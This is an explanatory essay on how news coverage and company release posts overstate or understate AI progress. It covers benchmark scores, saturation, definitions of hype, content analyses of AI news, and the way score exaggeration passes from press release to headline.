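# Overstated AI progress in the news, and how benchmark gains are reported as breakthroughs

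## What does it mean to overstate AI progress?

People overstate progress in artificial intelligence (AI) when they claim more than the evidence supports. They might say that a model can do something nobody has seen it do, or that a few more correct answers on an exam will soon eliminate a profession. Most people learn about AI progress from the news, and much of that news starts from a test score. A company runs a new model through a set of standard tests and publishes some of the results in a release post, which announces the model to the public. Journalists then have to explain what the numbers mean for work, science or daily life. Critics often accuse others of overstating AI progress, and they use the charge rather loosely. Checking whether it is fair requires some understanding of the scores and of which part of a claim went too far.

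### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that the word comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface and measured other heights from it. In the 1960s, computer buyers adopted the idea and ran the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces AI benchmarks to the 1980s, when researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to work on common tasks with shared training data and a referee who scored every entry. This was meant to keep the field from accepting attractive theories that did not perform well.

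*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. A sample high-school mathematics question is, roughly, "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The choices are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because both ends of the list count.

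The researchers give the model a question, sometimes preceded by up to five solved examples, and look at the probability it assigns to each of the four answer letters as the next piece of text. The most likely letter counts as its answer, which is marked right or wrong regardless of how confident the model was. The score is the percentage of the 14,079 test questions answered correctly, so random guessing yields about 25%.

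In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU benchmark. Unspecialised online workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score roughly 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several models had passed 90% by 2026.

### State of the art and saturation

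A model is "state of the art" when it has the best score on a particular benchmark, but release posts tend to apply the phrase to whole fields of work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a new model in *GPT-6 Astra* and described it as state of the art on software engineering, among other things. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, grouped benchmarks by subject for the research organisation Epoch AI and ranked Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Both claims may be defensible, since each depends on the choice of tests.

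New records mean little once a benchmark is saturated, which happens when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when both the differences between the top models are too small to separate from chance and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can expect on that test. If the top models have similar scores well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better method may widen the gaps again.

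To measure the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best models on a benchmark and divide the gap between first and fifth place by the gap that chance could easily produce. If that ratio is R, their index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the actual gap is much smaller than the chance gap and near 0 when it is much larger. Suppose the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. Their formula counts those questions as only 100 (the square root), so that very large tests don't dominate the comparison, and this makes the chance gap about four points. R is then about one half and the index is 0.78, which they class as high.

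Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or above on the saturation index. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also rises when all models are stuck at a mediocre level, and models may not have mastered all 29 tests. On a well-made test, saturation can mean that models really can do the task. It is misleading when the test was too short or too shallow to show the differences that remain. Companies also drop old benchmarks from their release posts for reasons of cost or image, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

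### Frames and hype

A frame is the angle a news story takes through its choice of facts, sources and words. For example, a journalist who learns that a model answered 94% of the questions on a law exam correctly can write about cheap legal advice or about the 6% it got wrong, and can interview the company's chief executive or a professor with no stake in the product. These choices leave readers with quite different impressions of the same score, even when every statement in the story is true.

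Hype is harder to define because people use the word in several senses. In everyday use it means exaggeration. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief, describes a gap between speculated and actual capabilities. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype more strictly as any claim about an AI system's performance that is not supported by evidence or rigorous theory.

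Sociologists who study technological expectations also consider the volume of coverage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) use the term "hype" only when inflated language and rising media attention occur together. Inflated language includes superlatives, talk of revolutions or breakthroughs, and comparisons with electricity or fire. The researchers judge media attention relative to earlier coverage, so a topic with a few dozen articles a year can qualify if it had far fewer before.

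This definition leaves open whether the excited claims are true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes rising expectations as often followed by disappointment, but sometimes by a breakthrough. Judging accuracy requires one more condition, so hype here means rising attention combined with language that goes beyond the evidence. Finding out how often press coverage fits that description requires counting articles.

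### Result, ability and effect

A headline about AI can combine three claims that need different evidence. An invented example is "AI masters the law: record 94% exam score spells end for junior lawyers by 2029."

The result is that a model scored 94% on a certain set of legal questions, and that no model had scored higher. This is the easiest part to check. A reader needs to know which questions were used, who ran the test and under what conditions, and whether someone else gets the same score.

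With the words "masters the law", the writer moves from the questions on the exam to legal questions in general, a step the score alone does not justify. Reynolds (2026) shows why with a similar case in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A high score fits the description "general legal reasoning", but it fits "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. All three would lead us to expect the same answers on the test, but different results when a client needs a memo that cites current law and the model has to find that law first. Researchers call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no finite set of examples can stand for a general ability such as understanding language.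 That seems right as a warning about labels, but benchmarks can still be useful, which Raji and colleagues do not deny.

The claimed effect is that junior lawyers will be gone by 2029. For that to happen, even a model with real legal ability would have to become a product, law firms would have to buy it, someone would have to check its work, and partners would have to decide to hire fewer people as a result. An exam score isn't direct evidence for any of these steps, and the 2029 date needs separate evidence.

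Separate studies can't always be combined to supply the missing steps. Reynolds's main point is that good grounds for each of two inferences are not necessarily good grounds for making one after the other. For example, a study of exam scores tested a bare model on supplied texts, while a study of lawyers who review AI-written memos tested a product with a search tool and a human reviewer, so the conclusion of the first may not be the starting point of the second. The gap has had practical consequences. Vendors of legal research tools cited the tools' design when advertising them as free of hallucinations (confident false statements), but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

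Since the three claims are separate, a story can be right about one and wrong about another. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported this in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a headline that begins "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The result was correct, but the headline overstated AI's mathematical ability, because harder problems were already known. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other systems solved none. Bloom had picked the 68 for their interest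 and difficulty, so the score is weak evidence of how AI would do on easier open problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom also explain why a list of successes, however impressive, is weak evidence of ability. Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail, which gives readers "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI did give a denominator when it released hundreds of new mathematical papers in October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company reported full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, or about 9%. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check step by step.

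The result and the ability in this case were both remarkable, but the near-term effect was not. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, and he did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. A reporter who described the mathematics correctly but promised faster phones would still have overstated the effect.

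### Judging at the time and judging afterwards

There are two ways to decide whether somebody overstated progress, and they can give different answers. Vicsek and colleagues note that people generally take hype to mean "exaggerations or flawed predictions", which covers both. An exaggeration goes beyond the evidence available when the writer made the claim, while a flawed prediction fails to come true.

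Suppose law firms do stop hiring juniors by 2029. The invented headline would have been right about the effect, but its writer would still have had poor grounds for it, since a 94% exam score is little reason to expect firms to stop hiring. A careful forecast can also fail because of something nobody could have foreseen. It is fairer to judge a journalist or company by the evidence available at the time, though later events are a better guide to how far to trust the next claim of the same kind. The headline about the last high wall looks a little better judged by later events than by the evidence of the time. Within a month OpenAI had hundreds of results on open problems, though its model had no reported result on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

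Hindsight can only test claims that could turn out to be false. "AI will transform the law" has no date and no measurable outcome, so no event could refute it. Coyne points to a related difficulty: many companies' claims about what their products can do now are really claims about what future products will do. Such a claim may be false now but come true later, so a reader has to decide whether it describes the present or predicts the future before judging it.

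Understatement is the opposite error, and the same tests apply to it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. Extending the trend from existing models, the paper estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to get 80% right, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. In 2023, *TinyGSM* reported passing 80% with small models built on one of 1.3 billion parameters, millions of times below the estimate. Those models trained on practice problems that a larger model wrote, and a second model picked out the best answers.

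Cobbe and colleagues were not at fault, given the evidence available in 2021. They called their extrapolation naive, and the same paper showed that adding a second model to check answers helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. A journalist who reported only the 10¹⁶ figure and wrote that school mathematics was out of reach for AI would have failed both tests.

Any of the three claims can be understated. A low score may reflect a faulty test. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that, among the tasks models often failed in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many had checks that rejected working code. The effect is perhaps the easiest claim to understate, because it takes longest to show. Aaronson was impatient with people who dwelt on the lack of immediate uses for the October mathematics. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the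 new ideas could put some of them to practical use, but he did not say when.

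## How often does news coverage overstate AI progress?

Researchers have rarely measured directly how often news coverage overstates AI progress. To do so, they would have to collect claims from news stories, compare each one with the evidence available when the journalist wrote it, and count how many went too far. Most have instead done content analyses, which count features that are easier to recognise, such as whether a story dwells on benefits or risks, whom the journalist quoted, and whether the text contains words like "revolutionary". These studies give a fairly good picture of the tone of AI news and of the people who shape it, but only indirect evidence of overstatement, because optimistic and pessimistic stories alike can either describe AI's abilities accurately or exaggerate them.

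### Three US newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues, who define hype as inflated language combined with rising media attention, conducted the content analysis closest to this question. They gathered articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph, 100 of them from the *Journal*. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 features and generally agreed with one another in a test on a subset.

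Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The lead for benefits depends heavily on the *Journal*, a business paper, where 58% of articles were mainly positive and 27% mainly negative. The *Post* was the most critical, with 50% negative and 29% positive. The *Times* also leaned negative, 43% to 38%. If each paper counted equally, benefits would lead by about two percentage points.

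The coders also looked for hype, meaning grandiose expectations of AI, and for disappointment, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither. Disappointment was more common than hype and sometimes ran through a whole article, as in a *Times* piece on IBM's once-famous Watson system. Hype appeared in few articles, usually in a sentence or two connected to industry figures with a stake in the product. Over half the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, though over half also described some AI system as working well. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses.

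To measure media attention, Vicsek and colleagues counted the AI articles in the same papers from 2010 to 2024. The number was low until 2015, peaked in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. Because the year the students coded was in a dip and hype language was scarce, the researchers concluded that AI was not in a hype phase in these papers. They call it a phase of disillusionment, in which expectations are still more positive than negative but not extravagant.

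This is good evidence against the idea that the press always hypes AI, but it covers only one year and three elite newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues think the *Times* and the *Post* may be more critical than other outlets. They recommend a similar study of the surge that began in 2023, when the rising number of articles would have met half of their definition of hype.

### Who the journalist quotes

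In the US study, the share of mainly positive articles varied most with whom the journalist quoted. Vicsek and colleagues counted as invested sources people who build, sell or fund the AI system the story discusses, including university researchers if the story is about their own system. Of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 46% of the 115 that also quoted other people and 12% of the 41 that quoted no invested sources.

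Four out of five articles also quoted at least one invested source, and a quarter quoted nobody else. Articles that quoted only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as those that quoted only people without a stake.

These figures can't show that the quotations caused the positive tone. An article's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, since a journalist covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one covering a biased hiring tool will call its critics. Of the articles with only invested sources, 21% still focused mostly on AI's drawbacks, because the writers added their own objections. The share was 38% in the *Times* and 7% in the *Journal*.

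Sources with a stake in AI also seem to have been prominent in British coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), an earlier study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives. Companies supplied 33% of the distinct sources and universities 17%. Journalists often presented AI products as solutions to public problems such as cancer, and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution.

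The Reuters Institute's summary of the findings for general readers, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, misreports even that 33%, giving it as the share of articles based on industry sources.

An academic source may also have commercial ties, so a reader who sees a professor quoted on a new model can't assume that the professor has no stake in it. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. More than half of the scholars had no news mentions. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 65% of all news mentions but only 18% of academic citations. They may get more coverage partly because large technology companies hire researchers who are already prominent.

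Nielsen later argued more broadly, in his essay *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, that research shows coverage is generally positive, led by industry, and tends to take claims about AI at face value, even though many people in the technology industry complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. He cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI.

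Nielsen is persuasive about who sets the agenda, but the argument that this leads to hype is weaker. The share of articles that concern company news, 60%, is little evidence of whether the articles are accurate. A story about a new phone can come straight from a press release and contain no false statement about AI. It would be misleading if the company's claim went beyond the evidence and the journalist repeated it unchecked, but the 60% figure doesn't separate such stories from the rest.

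### Coverage since ChatGPT

News about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) grew so quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that researchers began using software to do much of the work of classifying articles. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) analysed 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets around the world in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission and the European Parliament. Monthly volume stayed below 1,000 articles throughout 2022, had grown twelvefold by June 2023, and had nearly halved by March 2025. A machine-learning model labelled each article positive, neutral or negative. Positive was the most common label throughout the period, and fewer than 30% of the articles were labelled negative.

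Most of the positive headlines were about progress and investment among start-ups, and others reported awards that start-ups had won. A headline like "Start-up raises $50 million" would presumably count as positive whether or not the start-up's product works.

Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade publications were more positive than national news media. Companies that don't use AI received little attention, so readers mostly heard about firms that had found a reason to adopt it. This could make AI's effect on business look larger than it is, even if every article is correct.

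Other studies found more caution in news coverage, especially in North America. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story and to label its tone. Cautionary morals, such as those about risk or the need for regulation, were 15 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. An estimated 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

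To test whether this reflected a special worry about AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that matched the same search terms but were mainly about something else. North American outlets were more negative in these articles too, at 41%. When they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 points to 5, so most of it seems to reflect a generally gloomier style of journalism. In every region, the AI stories were less likely to be negative than the comparison stories.

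Magalhães and Smit offer a different reading in a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with systems like ChatGPT but also a good deal of tension and doubt, according to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article. The recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly have a huge impact of an unknown kind. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

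Magalhães doesn't think this excuses the journalists. He argues that they served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it. Calling AI inevitable is also a claim about its effects, and it is too vague to test. A newspaper can avoid superlatives and still give readers the impression that enormous change is certain.

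Brazilian coverage looks worse in *Journalistic Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, which analyzes 104 articles from *O Globo* and *Folha*, the latter also covered by Magalhães and Smit. It concludes that coverage was superficial, with little diversity of opinion. This doesn't strictly contradict Magalhães and Smit, since a newspaper can convey uncertainty about AI while quoting a narrow range of people, but it suggests that the verdict on a newspaper depends on what the researcher looks for.

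### Why the findings conflict

The share of negative stories, one of the few figures comparable across several studies, ranges from 13% to 37%.

| Study | News covered | What the coders labelled | Mainly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–22 | Whole articles (students) | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions, 2022–24 | Whole articles (language models) | 33% in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
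| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Generative AI in mainstream media worldwide, 2022–25 | Articles (machine-learning model) | Under 30% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | AI in Danish companies, 2025 | Headlines and subheadings (journalists) | 21% |

The two North American figures are close, although one comes from before ChatGPT and the other mostly from after it. This suggests that the choice of outlets matters more than the year, at least for tone. In the US study, the *Post* and the *Journal* differed by 23 points, which is more than North American stories differed from those in other regions in Piper and Pearman's data.

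The choice of outlets in a study is often partly accidental. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found 178,172 relevant links to news sites in six countries but could retrieve only 31,252 articles, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Large automated studies may therefore lean towards free news sites, while studies that people code by hand often choose prestigious newspapers. In the US part of their sample, coverage also varied by political leaning, with right-leaning outlets writing most about malicious use of AI and left-leaning outlets writing most about its social, economic and environmental harms.

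Researchers also define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues treat it as always enthusiastic, while Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, also include overly pessimistic views. They studied the buzzwords, writers and section placement of 724 articles from 26 African countries. They found 36% of the articles in technology sections and 19% in business sections, and took this as a sign that the press emphasises AI's practical uses over its wider social implications.

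If a business page ran a plainly worded story about a new customer-service chatbot and quoted only the company that makes it, the Reuters Institute's researchers would count the story as led by industry. Vicsek and colleagues would probably code it as positive but not as hype, while Nkoala and colleagues would see its place on the business page as part of the pattern that contributes to hype. Each group would be right by its own definition, but none would have checked whether the chatbot works.

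How much text researchers read can also change the result. Vicsek and colleagues note that most studies of coverage after ChatGPT looked only at headlines or parts of articles, because there were so many articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for instance, examines 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Some of the studies Vicsek and colleagues reviewed found more emphasis on risks than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Nielsen cites early work that found UK headlines about generative AI alternating between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

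Headlines lend themselves to extremes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, headlines in general have become more negative, in both quality and tabloid journalism. A study of AI headlines could therefore find growing alarm even if journalists' views of AI had not changed. But many people see only the headline, so headline studies may describe what the public encounters better than studies of full articles do.

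### Tone and accuracy

All of these studies would give a positive label to a story that correctly reports an impressive result and a negative label to one that wrongly predicts mass unemployment next year. Only the second story overstates AI progress, so a count of positive stories could rank them the wrong way round. The same problem appears in the European study, for which Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also collected 4,813 articles from sites that experts had identified as frequent spreaders of false information. These sites tended to present generative AI as either an almost magical solution or a coming catastrophe, yet the most common label for their articles was neutral.

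Counting superlatives has a similar weakness, because talk of breakthroughs is normal in science news and often appears beside the qualifications that would make it fair. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used a language model to identify the frames of science stories in general. It found a frame of breakthrough, hype or novelty in 87% of positive news articles, but almost all of the news coverage also included caution about uncertainty or limitations. Such language would be a special problem in AI coverage only if AI stories used it more often, or with fewer qualifications, than other science stories.

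*AnthroScore* (2024) measured how strongly texts describe AI as if it were human. News headlines did this more than the abstracts of research papers, even when the comparison included only papers that the news articles cited. Verbs such as "beat", "fool" and "hire" were typical of the most humanlike headlines. A headline like "AI beats doctors" suggests a general contest between AI and doctors, when the paper may report only that a model gave more correct answers on a set of test cases. These results are evidence that the wording grows stronger between the paper and the headline, but they cover only one kind of exaggeration and don't show how many headlines were false.

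Researchers even more rarely compare stories with what happened afterwards, and doing so might reverse some verdicts. One day before the end of the period that Vicsek and colleagues studied, *The Wall Street Journal* published an article whose headline said that AI hype "doesn't always match reality". ChatGPT appeared five months later. In an article from Corvinus University, her employer, Vicsek says that generative AI was technologically mature well before 2022 but that the press paid it relatively little attention. The *Journal*'s scepticism about the products and promises of the time may have been quite reasonable. But classing such articles as sober and balanced can't show whether they prepared readers well for the next year.

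The newest full-year count, the Danish one, also stops at the end of 2025, so it misses the mathematical results of 2026 and the coverage that followed. Researchers could start filling these gaps with the datasets that Vicsek and colleagues and Piper and Pearman have published. They could extract every specific claim about a result, an ability or a future effect and check it against the evidence of its time. Some of the articles are more than four years old, so researchers could also check dated predictions against events. The share of claims that failed would be a direct estimate of how often the news overstates AI progress, and the same checks would show how often it understates it.

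## How does a benchmark score become a breakthrough story?

Several people handle a benchmark score before it reaches a reader, so even if researchers checked thousands of claims in news stories, they might not know who had introduced the exaggerations. People at the company run the tests, decide which results to publish, and choose what to call the ability behind each one. The company then publishes a release post, often along with a livestream, press briefings and social media posts. Reporters turn this material into stories, often within hours, and editors write the headlines. Any of these people can exaggerate the claim a little, and those who handle it later may not notice.

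### Running the tests

Companies usually run the tests in their release posts themselves and are largely free to choose how. They can let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, give it extra tools, or ask each question many times and score only the most common answer. Each of these can raise a score without any change to the model.

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gives an example from 2024. OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4o had worked through the questions step by step, and the other models in the comparison had not. Without the step-by-step method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduces its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4, a gap Chan thinks probably means very little. OpenAI's caption mentioned the method but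 didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

Anthropic's release post for Claude 3 had a similar problem. It compared Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although newer versions had since come out. Chan found that a newer version beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He doesn't call this deceptive, since Anthropic used published figures and mentioned higher ones in a footnote. He also thinks Opus was slightly better in practice.

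Test conditions also change from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critical post about SWE-bench Verified, lists changes in how companies have run that programming benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool, then tested its next generation on all 500 without the tool. OpenAI has used a subset of 477 tasks since its o3-mini model. Anthropic averaged the results of 5 attempts for some later models and 25 for another. In a table of these scores, a gap of a point or two may come from the set-up rather than the models.

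The essay attributes some of these changes to ordinary chaos in the weeks before a launch. If technical problems spoil a few of the planned runs, the team may report an average of fewer runs to avoid delaying the release.

### Choosing which scores to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied how companies choose the scores they publish. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading AI developers released in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks from 112 of the releases; the announcements for the other 27 included none.

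Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were reported by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular one, a set of problems from a 2025 American school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the releases analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two new models may therefore find few scores that both companies published. With so many tests to choose from, a company is also likely to find some on which its model leads.

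Baack and colleagues could only see the tests that companies mentioned, so these figures don't show that companies hide bad results. Some of the variety is expected, because the dataset includes models that produce images, sound or video, which need different tests from chatbots. The data cover only one year, so they can't show whether the variety is growing.

Companies also increasingly write the tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half dated from 2025. Criticism doesn't seem to stop companies from citing a test. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, came after a July 2025 review reported errors in many of its chemistry and biology answers.

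None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Companies usually put safety and bias results in model cards, technical documents that fewer people read. A reporter who works from the announcement alone will therefore see the gains in ability and few of the risks.

### Naming the ability

Companies also use the release post to tell readers what ability each score represents. LiveCodeBench, for example, was designed to test programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have used it as evidence of "reasoning". xAI first labelled it as coding and later as "cost-efficient intelligence", and one of Alibaba's labels was "text".

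Programming problems take some reasoning, so the label "reasoning" isn't false, but it may lead to a different story. A reporter will probably associate a record in coding with programmers, but may associate a record in reasoning with almost any job.

GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark in the dataset, has a similar history. Its questions were written for experiments on how people might supervise very capable AI, so they had to be hard enough that non-experts couldn't check the answers. Baack and colleagues class it as a test of general knowledge, but all of its questions are in physics, chemistry or biology.

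Claims about AI's effects can also come from a benchmark's own paper. The papers for two popular tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, describe the aim of tracking progress towards "Expert AGI". The term comes from a framework in which such a system would match the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and industries could begin to replace workers with machines. A journalist who links a high score on one of these tests to the future of jobs may be following the test's paper.

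Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standardised measurements and more as flexible material for a story of progress. Their evidence supports this for the choice of tests and labels, but they did not study whether the scores are accurate.

### From press release to headline

The Claude 3 announcement described "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". *Ars Technica* described Claude 3 in a headline as "claimed to have 'near-human' abilities". Chan calls this breathless, which is a little unfair because the headline presents the phrase as a claim. But it keeps the company's most striking word, "near-human", and broadens "comprehension and fluency" to "abilities".

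The best evidence on how often wording carries over like this comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, as when a paper reports that wine drinkers get a disease more often and the press release says that wine causes it.

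Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggeration, depending on the kind of claim. Most news stories were exaggerated when the press release was, and few were otherwise.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories in each study that exaggerated.

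| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Giving stronger advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The pattern held for the first two rows but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a journalist added a warning not to eat too much, the coders would have counted the warning as exaggerated advice.

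These studies can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since a journalist who read only the scientific paper might have made the same leap. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tested this more rigorously. Nine UK press offices let the researchers suggest changes to randomly chosen press releases so that the wording matched the evidence. Among stories based on those releases, 56% of headlines matched the strength of the evidence, compared with 52% for the rest. The effect was small, partly because many of the other releases were already careful. The press covered 55% of the releases in both groups.

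So careful wording didn't seem to reduce universities' news coverage, and Sumner and colleagues also found no clear gain from exaggerating. But Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

The mechanism probably applies to AI, because technology reporters also work from text that the promoter of the result has written. The percentages can't be carried over, since nobody appears to have done the same count for AI release posts. A count would be difficult because Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but AI companies now mostly announce new models in blog posts and press releases, and the only fuller account may be a technical document that the company also wrote.

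The finding about coverage may not apply to large AI companies either. The press ignored about half of the university releases, but it will almost certainly cover a new model from OpenAI or Google. These companies may need strong wording even less than universities do to attract reporters, though they could still use it to attract customers and investors.

### Habits of wording

Journalists add exaggerations of their own. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists the habits found in more than 50 stories from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

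Several of these habits make software seem human. Journalists write that AI is taking over a task when people still supervise it, illustrate stories about data analysis with pictures of robots, or liken a program to the human brain. They also compare AI's performance with that of human professionals on one narrow task, as in the "AI beats doctors" example.

Writers also exaggerate when they call a tool revolutionary without evidence, compare it with electricity or the industrial revolution, make unsupported predictions, or get a study's findings wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to mystical language for ordinary computing, such as asking "the gods of artificial intelligence" to turn on a light.

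Some stories rely too much on the company whose product they cover. A *New York Times* article about the grading software Bakpax repeated phrases that Kapoor and Narayanan later found on the firm's archived website, such as the claim that it could "read students' handwriting". They warn against treating company staff and the researchers who built a system as neutral, which fits the earlier finding that stories quoting only sources with a stake were mostly positive.

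The remaining habits hide a system's limits. Journalists leave out the drawbacks, put them at the end, or attribute them to "skeptics" who supposedly miss the bigger picture. They overlook the people whose work keeps a system running, or describe the system as a black box that nobody can understand or be held responsible for.

The reporting habit most relevant to benchmark stories is giving a score without explaining it. Bloomberg reported that a crime-prediction algorithm "touts 90% accuracy" but did not explain what the 90% referred to. CNN reported, based on a review of existing studies, that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists. Near the end of the story, an expert said that the real finding was how poorly researchers tested such systems.

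The list in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* is useful, but it gives no figures for how often each habit occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they began the project after noticing that many articles misled in similar ways.

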